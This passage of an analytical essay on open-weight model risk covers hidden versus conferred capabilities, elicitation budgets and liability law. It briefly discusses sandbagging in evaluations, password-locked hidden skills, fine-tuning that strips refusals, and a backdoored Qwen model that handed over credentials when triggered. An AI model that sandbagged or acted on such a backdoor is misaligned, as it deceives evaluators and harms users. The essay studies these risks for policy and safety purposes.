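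Performance can also jump when a model learns a capability it lacked. A model that has learned nineteen of the twenty steps in a procedure still fails a test of the whole procedure, then passes once it learns the last one. An evaluator can anticipate this jump by testing the steps separately. Jumps from hidden capabilities are harder to anticipate, because the model may fail at every step until something elicits the capability.

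OpenAI already makes an exception for one kind of hidden capability, "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in evaluations than under real conditions. Where a model may be doing this, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or else use a cautious upper bound on the model's true results. The measured score is no longer sufficient because the evaluator has reason to think the model can do more. The same reasoning applies to a model that merely fails to show what it knows, but to apply it, an evaluator needs some view about whether the capability is latent.

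The budget rule is therefore a better definition of what should count as dangerous than the possession rule. Evidence about whether a capability is latent or absent is still useful for estimating what fine-tuning within the budget would achieve, at least until someone has done that fine-tuning.

### Allowing for better methods after release

Even an evaluator who uses the whole budget learns only what the model can do with the methods available at the time. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and has committed to reassessing as techniques improve. Reassessment helps much less after an open release, because nobody can recall published weights.

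The frameworks' safety margins are better suited to closed models for the same reason. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next assessment. That margin has to cover the time between two tests, while an open release needs one that covers the whole period in which anyone might still want to use the model. The EU Code requires developers of the most capable models to update their reports to the regulator at least every six months, which can improve the next release decision but does not affect copies already downloaded.

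The right margin is hard to set because nobody has a good general measure of how much elicitation improves after a release. Anthropic's early policy asked for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, but the company dropped that figure in 2024 because the science could not support confident predictions about the right size. Its 2025 policy called for new tests after six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation. According to METR's quotation from that policy, Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the improvements themselves.

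Tests can also leave out methods that already exist. In its public record of its policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as drawing several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason in steps. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating the models' capabilities was low, but an outsider with the weights could have added both techniques in an afternoon.

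Better methods may reduce the cost of revealing a capability more than the cost of conferring one. Let $M$ be the part of today's cost that comes from computing and from searching for a method, and $D$ the part that comes from hazardous data. If $M$ halves every $h$ years and $D$ stays the same, the cost after $t$ years is

$$C(t) = D + M \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

Suppose the two versions of Y both cost $200,000 today. For the version with a latent capability, the whole sum goes on computing and search. For the version without the capability, $180,000 goes on expert-made training data and $20,000 on computing. If $M$ halves every six months, these are the costs after release:

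| Years after release | Latent capability | Absent capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | $12,500 | $181,250 |
| 4 | $781 | $180,078 |

On release day, both versions are under the threshold at a budget of $1,000. Four years later, only the version with the latent capability is over the threshold. A developer that used the budget rule without asking where the capability came from would have treated the two versions alike, and could not have reversed the decision.

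The example's weak point is its assumption that $D$ stays the same. If an expert publishes the training data, or a newer model can write it, $D$ may suddenly fall to almost nothing for every model that lacks the capability. The halving time is also invented. The example therefore shows that two models with equal access costs today can carry different risks later if the costs consist of different things, but it doesn't prove that latent capabilities become cheap sooner. A developer that wants to use the budget rule for an open release should therefore record how much of the estimated cost comes from data, computing and the search for a method.

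On a marginal view of risk, the margin only has to cover the time until other open models overtake the developer's own, which could be months. If a newer open model offers the same chemistry for $500 two years after Y's release, an adversary has no reason to spend $12,500 on Y. But OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology relative to the tools available in 2021, so newer open models don't raise the threshold. Developers therefore couldn't avoid it through a series of releases that each added little.

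A developer can also deploy a model in stages before publishing the weights, which is irreversible. It first gives people partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and can change its plans in response. Casper and colleagues list staged deployment among the open problems in managing open-weight risk. If the developer lets outsiders fine-tune the model on its servers for six months, it can see which elicitation methods they use while it can still withdraw the model. This would help most with latent capabilities, which an outsider might uncover by accident. It would miss methods that need direct access to the weights, such as editing them to remove refusals.

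Withholding every model that might have a latent capability would bring back much of the saturation problem, since evaluators can rarely prove that a capability is absent, and false alarms also do harm. A more moderate policy would start from the budget rule and widen the margin when there is positive evidence of a latent capability. Such evidence could be that the developer left the hazardous text in the pretraining data, or that training on unrelated material raises the model's score on the dangerous capability.

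### Thresholds for closed models

The possession rule works better for a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune. Customers may reveal a capability with clever prompts and tools, but they cannot train in a new one. The main exception is that a customer can paste a fact found elsewhere into the prompt. So if X lacks the dangerous capability, its developer can offer it as a closed model without worrying much about the $500 route.

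This changes once the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Customers' training data then passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can reject suspicious examples or stop a run. The relevant amount of fine-tuning is whatever a customer could do without the developer noticing. OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning, like releasing weights, among the changes that can call for a new assessment. When OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model already judged to be below High, it ordinarily requires no further safety measures for the resulting model unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. The exemption would be easier to defend if the original test had included fine-tuning, but OpenAI's wording does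 not call for that for a closed model.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open model, so the developer also has to apply a budget rule to thieves. Thieves are likely to have large budgets. Google DeepMind notes that the actors who would gain most from help with chemical or biological weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose as substantial a theft threat as more capable groups. The $500 route to X therefore matters less while X is closed, unless a capable thief publishes the weights.

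Closed developers also have more options when they can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI responded by moving work on its more capable models into isolated test environments, restricting their access to networks and tools, and adding protection for the weights. These measures all depend on control of the weights, so a developer with the same doubts about an open-weight model can take them only before publishing the weights.

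## Who is responsible when a downloaded model is modified

The idleness view is about risk, so people can accept it and still think that blame depends on whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or conferred it. Suppose someone has downloaded a model, modified it and used it to help poison people. Investigators can then work out what resources the modification took, so they no longer need to use the distinction between revealing and conferring as a clue. If the distinction still matters to them, it must be for some other reason.

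Responsibility here includes blame for harm, the duty to pay for it, and duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing a model or documenting its training. Most AI law deals with these earlier duties.

### The case for blaming whoever made the capability

On one common view, a developer who publishes a model with hidden weapons chemistry has made a dangerous thing, while a developer whose model learns the chemistry from a stranger's documents has only supplied a general tool. The argument has three premises:

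1. People are responsible for a harm to the extent that they made the thing that caused it dangerous.
2. If fine-tuning reveals a capability, the developer made it. If fine-tuning confers a capability, the modifier made it.
3. Someone who freely and knowingly turns a general tool into a dangerous thing relieves the tool's supplier of responsibility.

The developer is therefore responsible for what fine-tuning reveals but not for what it confers. Call this the route argument.

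Premise 3 draws on *Causation in the Law* (1959), in which the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that we don't normally trace a harm back past a free, deliberate and informed human act. If a man buys petrol and burns down a house with it, he caused the fire and the petrol station did not. But stripping out a model's refusals to make a weapon is also a free, deliberate and informed act, so by the same principle it should relieve the developer of responsibility too, and the route would then make no difference. The route argument avoids this result only by limiting premise 3 to general tools, so it depends on premise 2 to show that a model with a hidden capability is worse than a general tool.

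Premise 2 is more plausible if it concerns what each party's contribution was useful for. The original training would help a pharmacist as well as a poisoner, while a collection of papers chosen for their hazardous content has few harmless uses. The premise can't be about how much work each party did, since retraining a filtered model takes a tiny fraction of the original computation.

A model that refuses chemistry requests usually learned its chemistry from general training too, so the hidden capability is a by-product. We usually blame people for by-products only if they knew or should have known about them.

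### The case for blaming whoever could foresee and prevent the harm

The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected Hart and Honoré's principle in "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1970). He argued that the more we can expect a human act, voluntary or not, the less it relieves the people who made it possible of responsibility. English judges reached a similar result in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). A decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and took the owner's jewellery. The judges held the decorator liable because theft was exactly the danger that locking the door would have guarded against.

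Applied to open weights, this reasoning gives a rival argument:

1. People must take reasonable care against harm they can foresee, including harm that others will do on purpose.
2. How much care is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on how easily they can prevent it.
3. If strangers can cheaply and predictably teach a model a dangerous capability, its developer can foresee this as well as it can foresee the removal of refusals, and must act before publication to prevent either.

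Cheap and predictable conferral therefore binds the developer as much as revealing does. The American judge Learned Hand expressed premise 2 as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Someone who omits a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ is the size of the loss. The formula is crude, not least because it puts a price on lives, but it helps to show where the two arguments differ.

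Suppose that publishing an unfiltered model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that causes $1 billion in damage, for an expected loss of $100,000. Filtering the pretraining data costs $50,000 and cuts the chance to 1 in 50,000, which reduces the expected loss to $20,000. Omitting the filter is careless, because spending $50,000 would have reduced the expected loss by $80,000. The developer could remove the remaining $20,000 only by withholding the model and giving up benefits worth, say, $20 million, so publishing the filtered model is not careless.

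The route argument leads to the same verdicts for a different reason. Under this argument, the developer of the unfiltered model is at fault because it did not take an easy precaution, regardless of who created the capability.

Now suppose somebody has posted a good set of hazardous training examples, and anyone can use it to teach the filtered model in an afternoon. The filter might then cut the chance of an attack only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,000. That lowers the expected loss by about $9,000, so omitting the filter is no longer careless. If the chance were 1 in 20 without the filter and 1 in 22 with it, the expected losses would be $50 million and about $45 million, and both developers should have withheld their models. When a capability is this easy to confer, the two developers are in the same position, and either both are at fault or neither is.

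### Three cases

In the simplest case, someone removes the refusals from a model that learned weapons chemistry in pretraining and uses it to plan an attack. The developer is partly responsible under both arguments. People have been training refusals out of open models for years, so a developer can't reasonably claim to be surprised.

The route and foreseeability arguments lead to different conclusions when the company could not have known about the capability. Suppose a contractor secretly trained the chemistry into the model and locked it behind a password, and no test available before release would have found it. The company is still responsible under the route argument, because the capability was in the weights it published. Under the foreseeability argument, it is not responsible if it supervised the contractor properly and tested the model well, which seems fairer.

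In another case, a developer filters virology out of its training data and publishes a model with no virology capability. A skilled group spends a year assembling hazardous documents, trains the model on them and uses it in an attack. The developer has little responsibility on either argument, because it supplied a general tool and had taken the main precaution available short of keeping the weights private.

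If the group then posts its documents, and a second developer publishes a similarly filtered model a month later, the arguments lead to different conclusions. The second developer is not responsible under the route argument, because it too supplied only a general tool. But it published knowing that anyone with a rented machine could now teach its model the virology, which makes it look more like the decorator who left the door unlocked than like a petrol station.

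This does let a criminal add to every developer's duties just by posting a file, which one could object to, but publishing a way to open a lock likewise gives the lock's maker a reason to change the design. The burden is also lighter than it seems, because a developer is at fault only for harm it could have prevented. If older open models are just as easy to train for the same task, withholding a new one would prevent very little harm.

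Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody intends harm at the fine-tuning stage. For example, a software company fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own code to find bugs, without knowing that the fine-tuned model can also break into other companies' networks. An employee later uses the model to steal data. The company's fine-tuning was not an informed act in Hart and Honoré's sense, so it does not relieve the model's original developer of responsibility.

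Under the route argument, the developer is responsible if the hacking skill was latent. But if the harmless training created the skill, by premise 2 the company that did the training made the dangerous thing, so it is responsible for something it neither wanted nor knew about. Premise 3 doesn't prevent this result, since it covers only people who act knowingly. The foreseeability argument gives a better answer, because it depends on which of the two companies could have known.

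Whether the skill was latent helps show whether the developer could have known about it. A developer can check for a latent skill before release by fine-tuning the model on harmless text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with encyclopedia articles. If the skill arose only from combining the model with the company's code, this check would not have found it, although the developer might still have known that models good at programming learn hacking easily. If neither company could have known, neither deserves blame, and the law has to decide on other grounds who pays.

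### What firearms law suggests

American firearms law has long covered objects that are not yet dangerous but soon could be. The US Code defines a machinegun as any weapon that shoots automatically, is designed to do so, or "can be readily restored" to do so. The Gun Control Act of 1968 counts as a firearm any weapon, including a starter gun, that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile by an explosion. Restoring suggests bringing back an ability the weapon once had, while converting suggests giving it a new one, which is rather like the distinction between revealing and conferring a capability.

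The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) has drawn a similar line within the machinegun definition, in rulings described in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. One TRW, Model M14* (2006). It reads "readily restored" as covering weapons that used to fire automatically and no longer do, and "designed to shoot" as covering weapons that have never fired automatically but would after a simple modification, such as filing or grinding a part. Both kinds are machineguns, so the owner's legal position is the same.

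The weapon in the Sixth Circuit's case was a semiautomatic rifle that a company had built from the cut-up receiver (the central housing) of an M-14 machinegun. ATF estimated that restoring automatic fire would take about 45 minutes. The owner's own expert said it could take six hours. The judges assumed six hours and still held that the rifle was readily restorable. They listed eight things that courts consider:

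- the time the work takes
- how difficult it is
- the knowledge and skill it requires
- the tools it requires
- whether any missing parts are easy to get
- the expense
- how much of the weapon has to change
- whether the work would damage the weapon

Most of these are components of access cost. ATF likewise counts a weapon as restorable if it needs replacements for missing parts. The judges also noted that an earlier court had considered the defendant's personal skill at converting guns. Considering personal skill raises the same difficulty as a capability that is easy for a chemist to access but hard for a student.

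In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the US Supreme Court applied the Gun Control Act to kits of parts that buyers assemble into guns at home. ATF had extended its rules to such kits in 2022, and manufacturers and others argued that the Act could never cover them. The Court rejected that claim seven to two. A person who had never seen the "Buy Build Shoot" kit before turned it into a pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. The Court compared this with converting a starter gun, which an unskilled person can do in under an hour. It reasoned that since the Act names starter guns, a kit that takes no more time, effort, expertise or special tools must also be readily convertible.

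The decision went against the kit's manufacturer even though the kit had never been a working gun. This supports the foreseeability argument, because ease of completion can matter more than whether an object ever had the dangerous ability. A regulator could adapt the starter gun comparison to AI by choosing a familiar modification as a benchmark, such as training the refusals out of a current open model with a public script. It could then treat the developer as having released any dangerous capability that takes no more effort to obtain than that modification, however people obtain it.

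The Court's test required the object to be a "weapon", meaning an instrument of combat, as well as easy to finish. The kit qualified as a weapon partly because its purpose was obvious. The Court noted that ATF has no authority over industrial tools or toys, even if they fire a projectile by an explosion, and a general-purpose language model is more like an industrial tool than a pistol kit. ATF's rule also exempts raw material such as an unformed block of metal, and a filtered model might count as raw material where chemistry is concerned. A defender of the route argument can therefore cite the same decision.

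The Court left the limits of "readily" open. It said some kits may be too incomplete to count, and compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until, at some point, it is no longer a heap. It also declined to extend its reasoning to the machinegun statute, which Congress passed at a different time and in different words. Reasoning that doesn't transfer automatically from one firearms law to another can't settle a question about AI.

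These statutes determine who must get a licence, keep sales records and check buyers' backgrounds, but not who is to blame for a shooting. A separate 2005 federal law shields gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. Ease of modification also matters more for models than for guns, because anyone can copy a modified model, while six hours of work on a rifle produces only one machinegun.

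Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, worried that people acting in good faith might struggle to tell which kits the Act covers. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem in AI by basing rules on the amount of computation, which a company can calculate in advance.

### How AI law counts a modification

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers must document their models. They must also assess and reduce a model's dangers if it is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.

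Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model.

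One reason the European Commission gives for shifting the duties is that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. The new provider of an ordinary model has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce that risk and notify the Commission.

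The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether it revealed or conferred a capability, and to whether the modified model is dangerous. The table compares three modifications of a model with about seven billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. The first two use figures from the experiments on hidden and absent capabilities described earlier, and the third is invented.

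| Modification | Share of original training computation | Over one third? |
|---|---|---|
| Training 100 times on one worked example, which may reveal a hidden skill | 0.00002% | No |
| Two passes through 24,453 papers on threat-related biology | 0.06% | No |
| Training on 200 billion tokens of Finnish newspapers | 36% | Yes |

A model this small falls below the Commission's usual threshold for general-purpose models, but this comparison concerns proportions. The attempt to teach threat-related biology would need about 600 times as much computation to reach the one-third threshold, which the harmless work on Finnish passes. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports another cheap modification. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public data set and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in an open Qwen model. When the model later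 ran inside a coding tool and encountered the backdoor's trigger, it handed over the project's credentials.

At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for the attack on filtered models, a modifier could spend about $7 million on modifying a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations before reaching one third of the original training compute. The modifier could therefore do much of what a seven-figure budget allows, including fine-tuning on the scale that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, without falling under the rule.

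The European Commission acknowledges that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability and that few modifications currently reach the compute threshold. Its guidelines are not binding, and they call for case-by-case assessment. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most companies can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. The rule suits that purpose. It would not make someone who trains a model to help build a weapon file technical documentation, but criminal law can deal with that person.

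A useful side effect of the rule is that the original developer remains a model's only provider when someone uses little compute to teach it a dangerous capability. If the original model has systemic risk, the developer should already have considered fine-tuning in its risk assessment, because the EU's Code of Practice counts fine-tuning as part of eliciting a model's capabilities. This is roughly what the foreseeability argument recommends. For less capable models, neither the developer nor the modifier has to assess systemic risk.

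*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, also uses computation, but to define the frontier models it covers, which are those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On the natural reading, a stranger's fine-tuning of a downloaded copy does not count toward the original developer's total.

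The law is less clear when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. Suppose a company downloads a model that took $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train and adds $2 \times 10^{24}$ of its own. The total is $1.01 \times 10^{26}$, just over SB 53's threshold of $10^{26}$, so the result seems to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computation that the person has used or intends to use, and this company contributed only about a fiftieth of the total. A court might well decide that it is not a frontier developer.

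SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A large developer must therefore publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time of an open release. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's conduct will "materially contribute" to serious harm on a large scale, for example through expert-level help with a biological weapon. This definition makes no exception for capabilities that someone else adds.

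An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have dealt with modifiers directly. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is 30% of the bill's main threshold of $10^{26}$, close to the Commission's one third, and it would likewise have missed dangerous modifications that need little compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

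### Who pays for the harm

Neither the European guidelines nor SB 53 determines who compensates victims. The European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that SB 53 does not make developers liable for downstream harm. That leaves the general law on defective products, which has long dealt with modified machines.

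In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to suit its products, and a worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for defective design, even if it could have foreseen the change, because someone else had deliberately bypassed a built-in safety feature. Courts in some other states do hold manufacturers liable for modifications they could foresee. New York's court later softened its position in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder. It held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn users about the danger of a foreseeable modification.

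Applying the *Robinson* rule to open weights would nearly reverse the route argument. Refusals are a built-in safety feature, so the developer of a model with a hidden weapons-chemistry capability would have a good defence once someone had deliberately removed the refusals. The defence seems weak on the merits, because refusals that a short script can remove are not a serious safeguard, unlike a gate that takes cutting tools to defeat. It is also unsettled whether American courts would treat published weights as a product.

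The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market can be liable as a manufacturer. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may offer little to people harmed by a model that a hobbyist modified and posted for free.

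### The role that remains for the distinction

According to the route argument, a developer is responsible for capabilities that fine-tuning reveals but not for those it confers. The cases count against this. If two developers had the same knowledge, took the same precautions and released models that were equally easy to adapt to the same harmful use, it is hard to see why one should bear more blame just because its model's weights already contained the chemistry. Much of the intuition that it should bear more blame probably comes from ordinary cases, in which the developer of the model with the hidden capability could have filtered its training data and didn't.

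The distinction does matter for identifying who else was involved. When fine-tuning confers a capability, somebody assembled the hazardous training data, and that person may be more to blame than the developer or even the person who ran the training. When fine-tuning reveals a capability, there may be no such person, because a single example or unrelated text may be enough to reveal it. Responsibility can also extend to distributors and governments. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) studies how their mistakes, and those of developers, could each contribute to an attack.

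The distinction also matters for deciding what to change afterwards. If the attacker revealed a capability, the developer can filter its data before training the next model. If the attacker conferred it on a model whose data the developer had already filtered, more filtering may achieve nothing, and regulators would do better to restrict access to the hazardous data or reconsider whether to allow open releases of models that learn the subject so easily. The developer and regulators couldn't choose between these responses just by knowing how much the attacker spent, so this is a use of the distinction that the idleness view doesn't rule out.

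Investigators can often find evidence of where a dangerous capability came from, because the original weights are public and an independent expert can fine-tune an untouched copy on harmless text. If the capability doesn't appear, they will also need the pretraining records. Usually only the developer has these, so a court trying to determine the source should require the developer to produce them.

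## What goes wrong when latent capability is overclaimed

Investigators looking into an attack can take months to work out where a model's dangerous capability came from, but an evaluator working before a release often has only two scores, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The second score may be much higher because the training data, the tools or the skill of the person doing the fine-tuning supplied what the model lacked. In that case, it would be an overclaim to conclude that the released weights already held the capability.

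Thorough testing makes it easier to overclaim latent capability. An evaluator looking for the worst case collects the best data available, pays specialists to write examples, gives the model a web browser and keeps the training run that scores highest. Each step helps reveal capabilities the model already has, but can also add new ones. Researchers who study animal minds have long faced the same problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which describes tests for AI agents based on animal experiments, explains that researchers must consider an animal's previous training and familiarity with the set-up before crediting it with a skill. A crow that opens a puzzle box at first sight provides stronger evidence of problem-solving ability than one drilled on similar boxes for a month.

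### Training on the test task

The clearest measurements of how much preparing models for a test can distort comparisons between them come from harmless tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test when training a model, such as adding question-and-answer material to the pretraining data. They don't count this as cheating, because the model doesn't have to see the test's actual questions.

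For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, the general knowledge test used in the password experiments, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared, and many older models that had scored no better than guessing improved by ten points or more.

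To check their explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated the lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same kind of material. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. Giving both groups more training removed the difference.

On MMLU, the fine-tuning seems mostly to have revealed knowledge. When the researchers hid the answer options, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their biology test, older and newer models trained with equal computation did about equally well. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more, so it would have been a mistake to read their 7-point lead as extra knowledge.

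The mathematics result is harder to interpret. Three passes through 200 million tokens of problems is about twice as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in trying to teach their filtered models biology. That could teach a model a good deal of mathematics, so an older model's jump from guessing to passing doesn't necessarily mean the skill was latent.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that this kind of levelling is highly sensitive to the choice of training data when it relies on example answers. The paper also tries training a model on a test's questions without giving it the answers. After training on half of the questions, the model scored almost the same on that half as on the other. A gain from this kind of training is better evidence of a latent capability, because the training contained no correct answers for the model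 to learn.

### The 2023 study of Llama 2 and pandemic agents

An early dispute about overclaiming concerned a much more serious capability. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal and colleagues organised a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain and release a pandemic virus, while making their pretended intentions obvious. The participants questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The ordinary version usually refused. The other version, which the researchers called "Spicy", had been fine-tuned once to remove the refusals, at a cost of about $200, and once on virology-specific information, for about $20.

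The Spicy model gave some participants nearly all the key information. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would make more people able to acquire pandemic agents, no matter how good the safeguards were at release. They acknowledged that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where openness does more harm than good.

Besides Llama 2's pretraining, the information could have come from the virology data, the web (which participants were free to search), or what the participants already knew. According to the paper, training the model further on the virology data "did not appear to change its overall performance". If that is right, the fine-tuning that mattered was the removal of refusals, which revealed what Llama 2 already had.

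The paper's first version did not include that statement. In the essay *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn says the researchers added it after critics complained that the team had trained the model on openly available virology papers, then blamed the model for what came out. That complaint is close to the definition of overclaiming. 1a3orn also objects that the revised paper contains no experiment to support the new statement. One of the researchers replied online that the team had compared the Spicy model with the ordinary one, using prompts to get around the ordinary model's refusals, and had been surprised to see no improvement. Readers of the paper had no way to assess that comparison.

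The study also had no group that worked with the internet alone. *Propaganda or Science* argues that a case against open models needs evidence that they provide information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that attackers are held back by lacking it. The researchers had used published sources to write the checklist for marking participants' progress, so an expert could evidently find the material without Llama 2. They respond in the paper that they never claimed otherwise, and that language models help people understand a complicated subject quickly and judge whether a plan is feasible. That is plausible, but an internet-only group would have tested it. One of the researchers later accepted that such a group would have made the study more rigorous, and that the study doesn't show that the open models of the time made bioterrorism by non-experts significantly more likely.

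A year later, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly found that the available evidence in the wider literature did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. It recommended studying how models affect every stage of developing and deploying a harmful agent. Its conclusion applied to the studies and models of 2024, and models have become far more capable since.

### The effect on a release decision

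An invented example shows what an overclaim can do to a decision. Suppose that releasing a model brings benefits worth 10 units and causes a loss of 100 units if a dangerous capability turns out to be cheap to obtain. If $p$ is the probability that it is cheap, the release is worth

$$10 - 100p$$

on average. The developer should therefore release if $p$ is below 0.1. It starts with an estimate of 0.05, which makes the release worth 5 units.

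The developer's evaluators then fine-tune the model to the danger level, using a data set that specialists spent a year writing. If the developer takes this success as proof that the capability was latent, it might raise its estimate to 0.3, which makes the release worth −20 units, and it withholds the model. If it recognises that the capability came mostly from the data, and that few others could assemble such data, it might raise the estimate only to 0.06. The release is then still worth 4 units and goes ahead.

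The same result can justify either estimate, depending on how often such training would succeed on a model from which the capability is expensive to obtain. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{cheap} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.05\,s_1}{0.05\,s_1 + 0.95\,s_0}$$

where $s_1$ is the chance of success if the capability is cheap to obtain and $s_0$ is the chance if it isn't. Let $s_1$ be 0.97 in both readings. An evaluator who assumes that the training would rarely work without a latent capability might set $s_0$ at 0.12, which gives 0.30. But a year of specialists' work might bring most models to the danger level. If $s_0$ is 0.8, the formula gives 0.06. The disagreement is entirely about $s_0$, and the evaluator can learn something about it by giving the same training to other models.

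If 0.06 is the better estimate, the developer and the public lose 4 units on average from overclaiming. Some of that loss may be in safety itself, because several kinds of research on AI security and safety need access to the weights, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Weak evidence can also make later warnings less credible. A developer that has twice withheld a model for reasons outsiders could easily refute will have trouble persuading them the third time, even if its evidence is good.

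### Safeguards aimed at the wrong source

When a model is dangerous after fine-tuning, the right safeguard depends on where the dangerous knowledge came from. Filtering the next model's pretraining data helps if the original weights held the knowledge, and restricting access to hazardous data helps if fine-tuning supplied it. A developer that misjudges the source can therefore choose a safeguard that does little.

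Suppose the developer in the example concludes that the capability was already in the weights and spends $3 million on training a new model from filtered text. Before any fine-tuning, the old model scored 25 on the dangerous-capability test and the new one scores 22. After training on the specialists' data, the old model scored 60 and the new one scores 58. The developer has spent $3 million to lower the fine-tuned score by 2 points, when it could have kept the data set secure for a tiny fraction of that.

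The opposite mistake, treating a latent capability as one that fine-tuning conferred, is just as wasteful. Restricting access to the specialists' data achieves little in that case, because unrelated text may be enough to bring the capability out, as encyclopedia articles were in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

Tools can supply a capability as well, and a filter on pretraining data cannot keep out what a model later looks up. OpenAI credited web browsing with part of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. Language models that operate specialist biology software are more troubling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites evidence that AI agents can now run biological design models, which makes those models accessible to novices. Filtering biology out of the agent's training data might do little about this, since much of the hazardous knowledge is in the specialist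 model. Restricting access to that model would address the source if it were still possible, but Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most biological design tools are open source and lack guardrails.

The skill of the person doing the fine-tuning is the hardest source to control, and it may not stay scarce. GovAI suggests that capable agents could help people remove the safeguards from specialist biology models by making fine-tuning easier. A developer that believes only its own staff could have done the fine-tuning should therefore consider how soon a downloadable agent could do it, and raise its estimate of $p$ accordingly.

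### When the alarm was right anyway

A defender of the idleness view can reply that an overclaim is harmless if the data that supplied the capability are public, because anyone can then repeat the fine-tuning and obtain the capability easily. On this view, the evaluator who put $p$ at 0.3 judged the danger correctly and was mistaken only in thinking that the knowledge was already in the model, when it came from the data.

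This reply weakens one of the criticisms of the Llama 2 study. The virology papers were public, and training on them cost about $20. Even if the papers, rather than the weights, had supplied everything that alarmed the researchers, an outsider could still have made the same Spicy model for about $220.

The reply does not address the missing internet-only group, which matters for judging how much Llama 2 added to what people could do without it. It also does not show that the developer in the example should withhold its model, because that decision depends on marginal risk too, and the same public data may work on older open models. Suppose the chance of the 100-unit loss is 0.28 with the older models alone and 0.30 once the new one is added. The release then adds an expected loss of only 2 units and is worth 8. The evaluator is right that the situation is dangerous, but withholding this model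 would reduce the danger only slightly.

So before dismissing an overclaim as a matter of labelling, one has to know whether the data are public and how they affect the models already available. In the example, the estimate depended on the specialists' data being private, and calling the capability latent hid this.

### Reading too much into a failure

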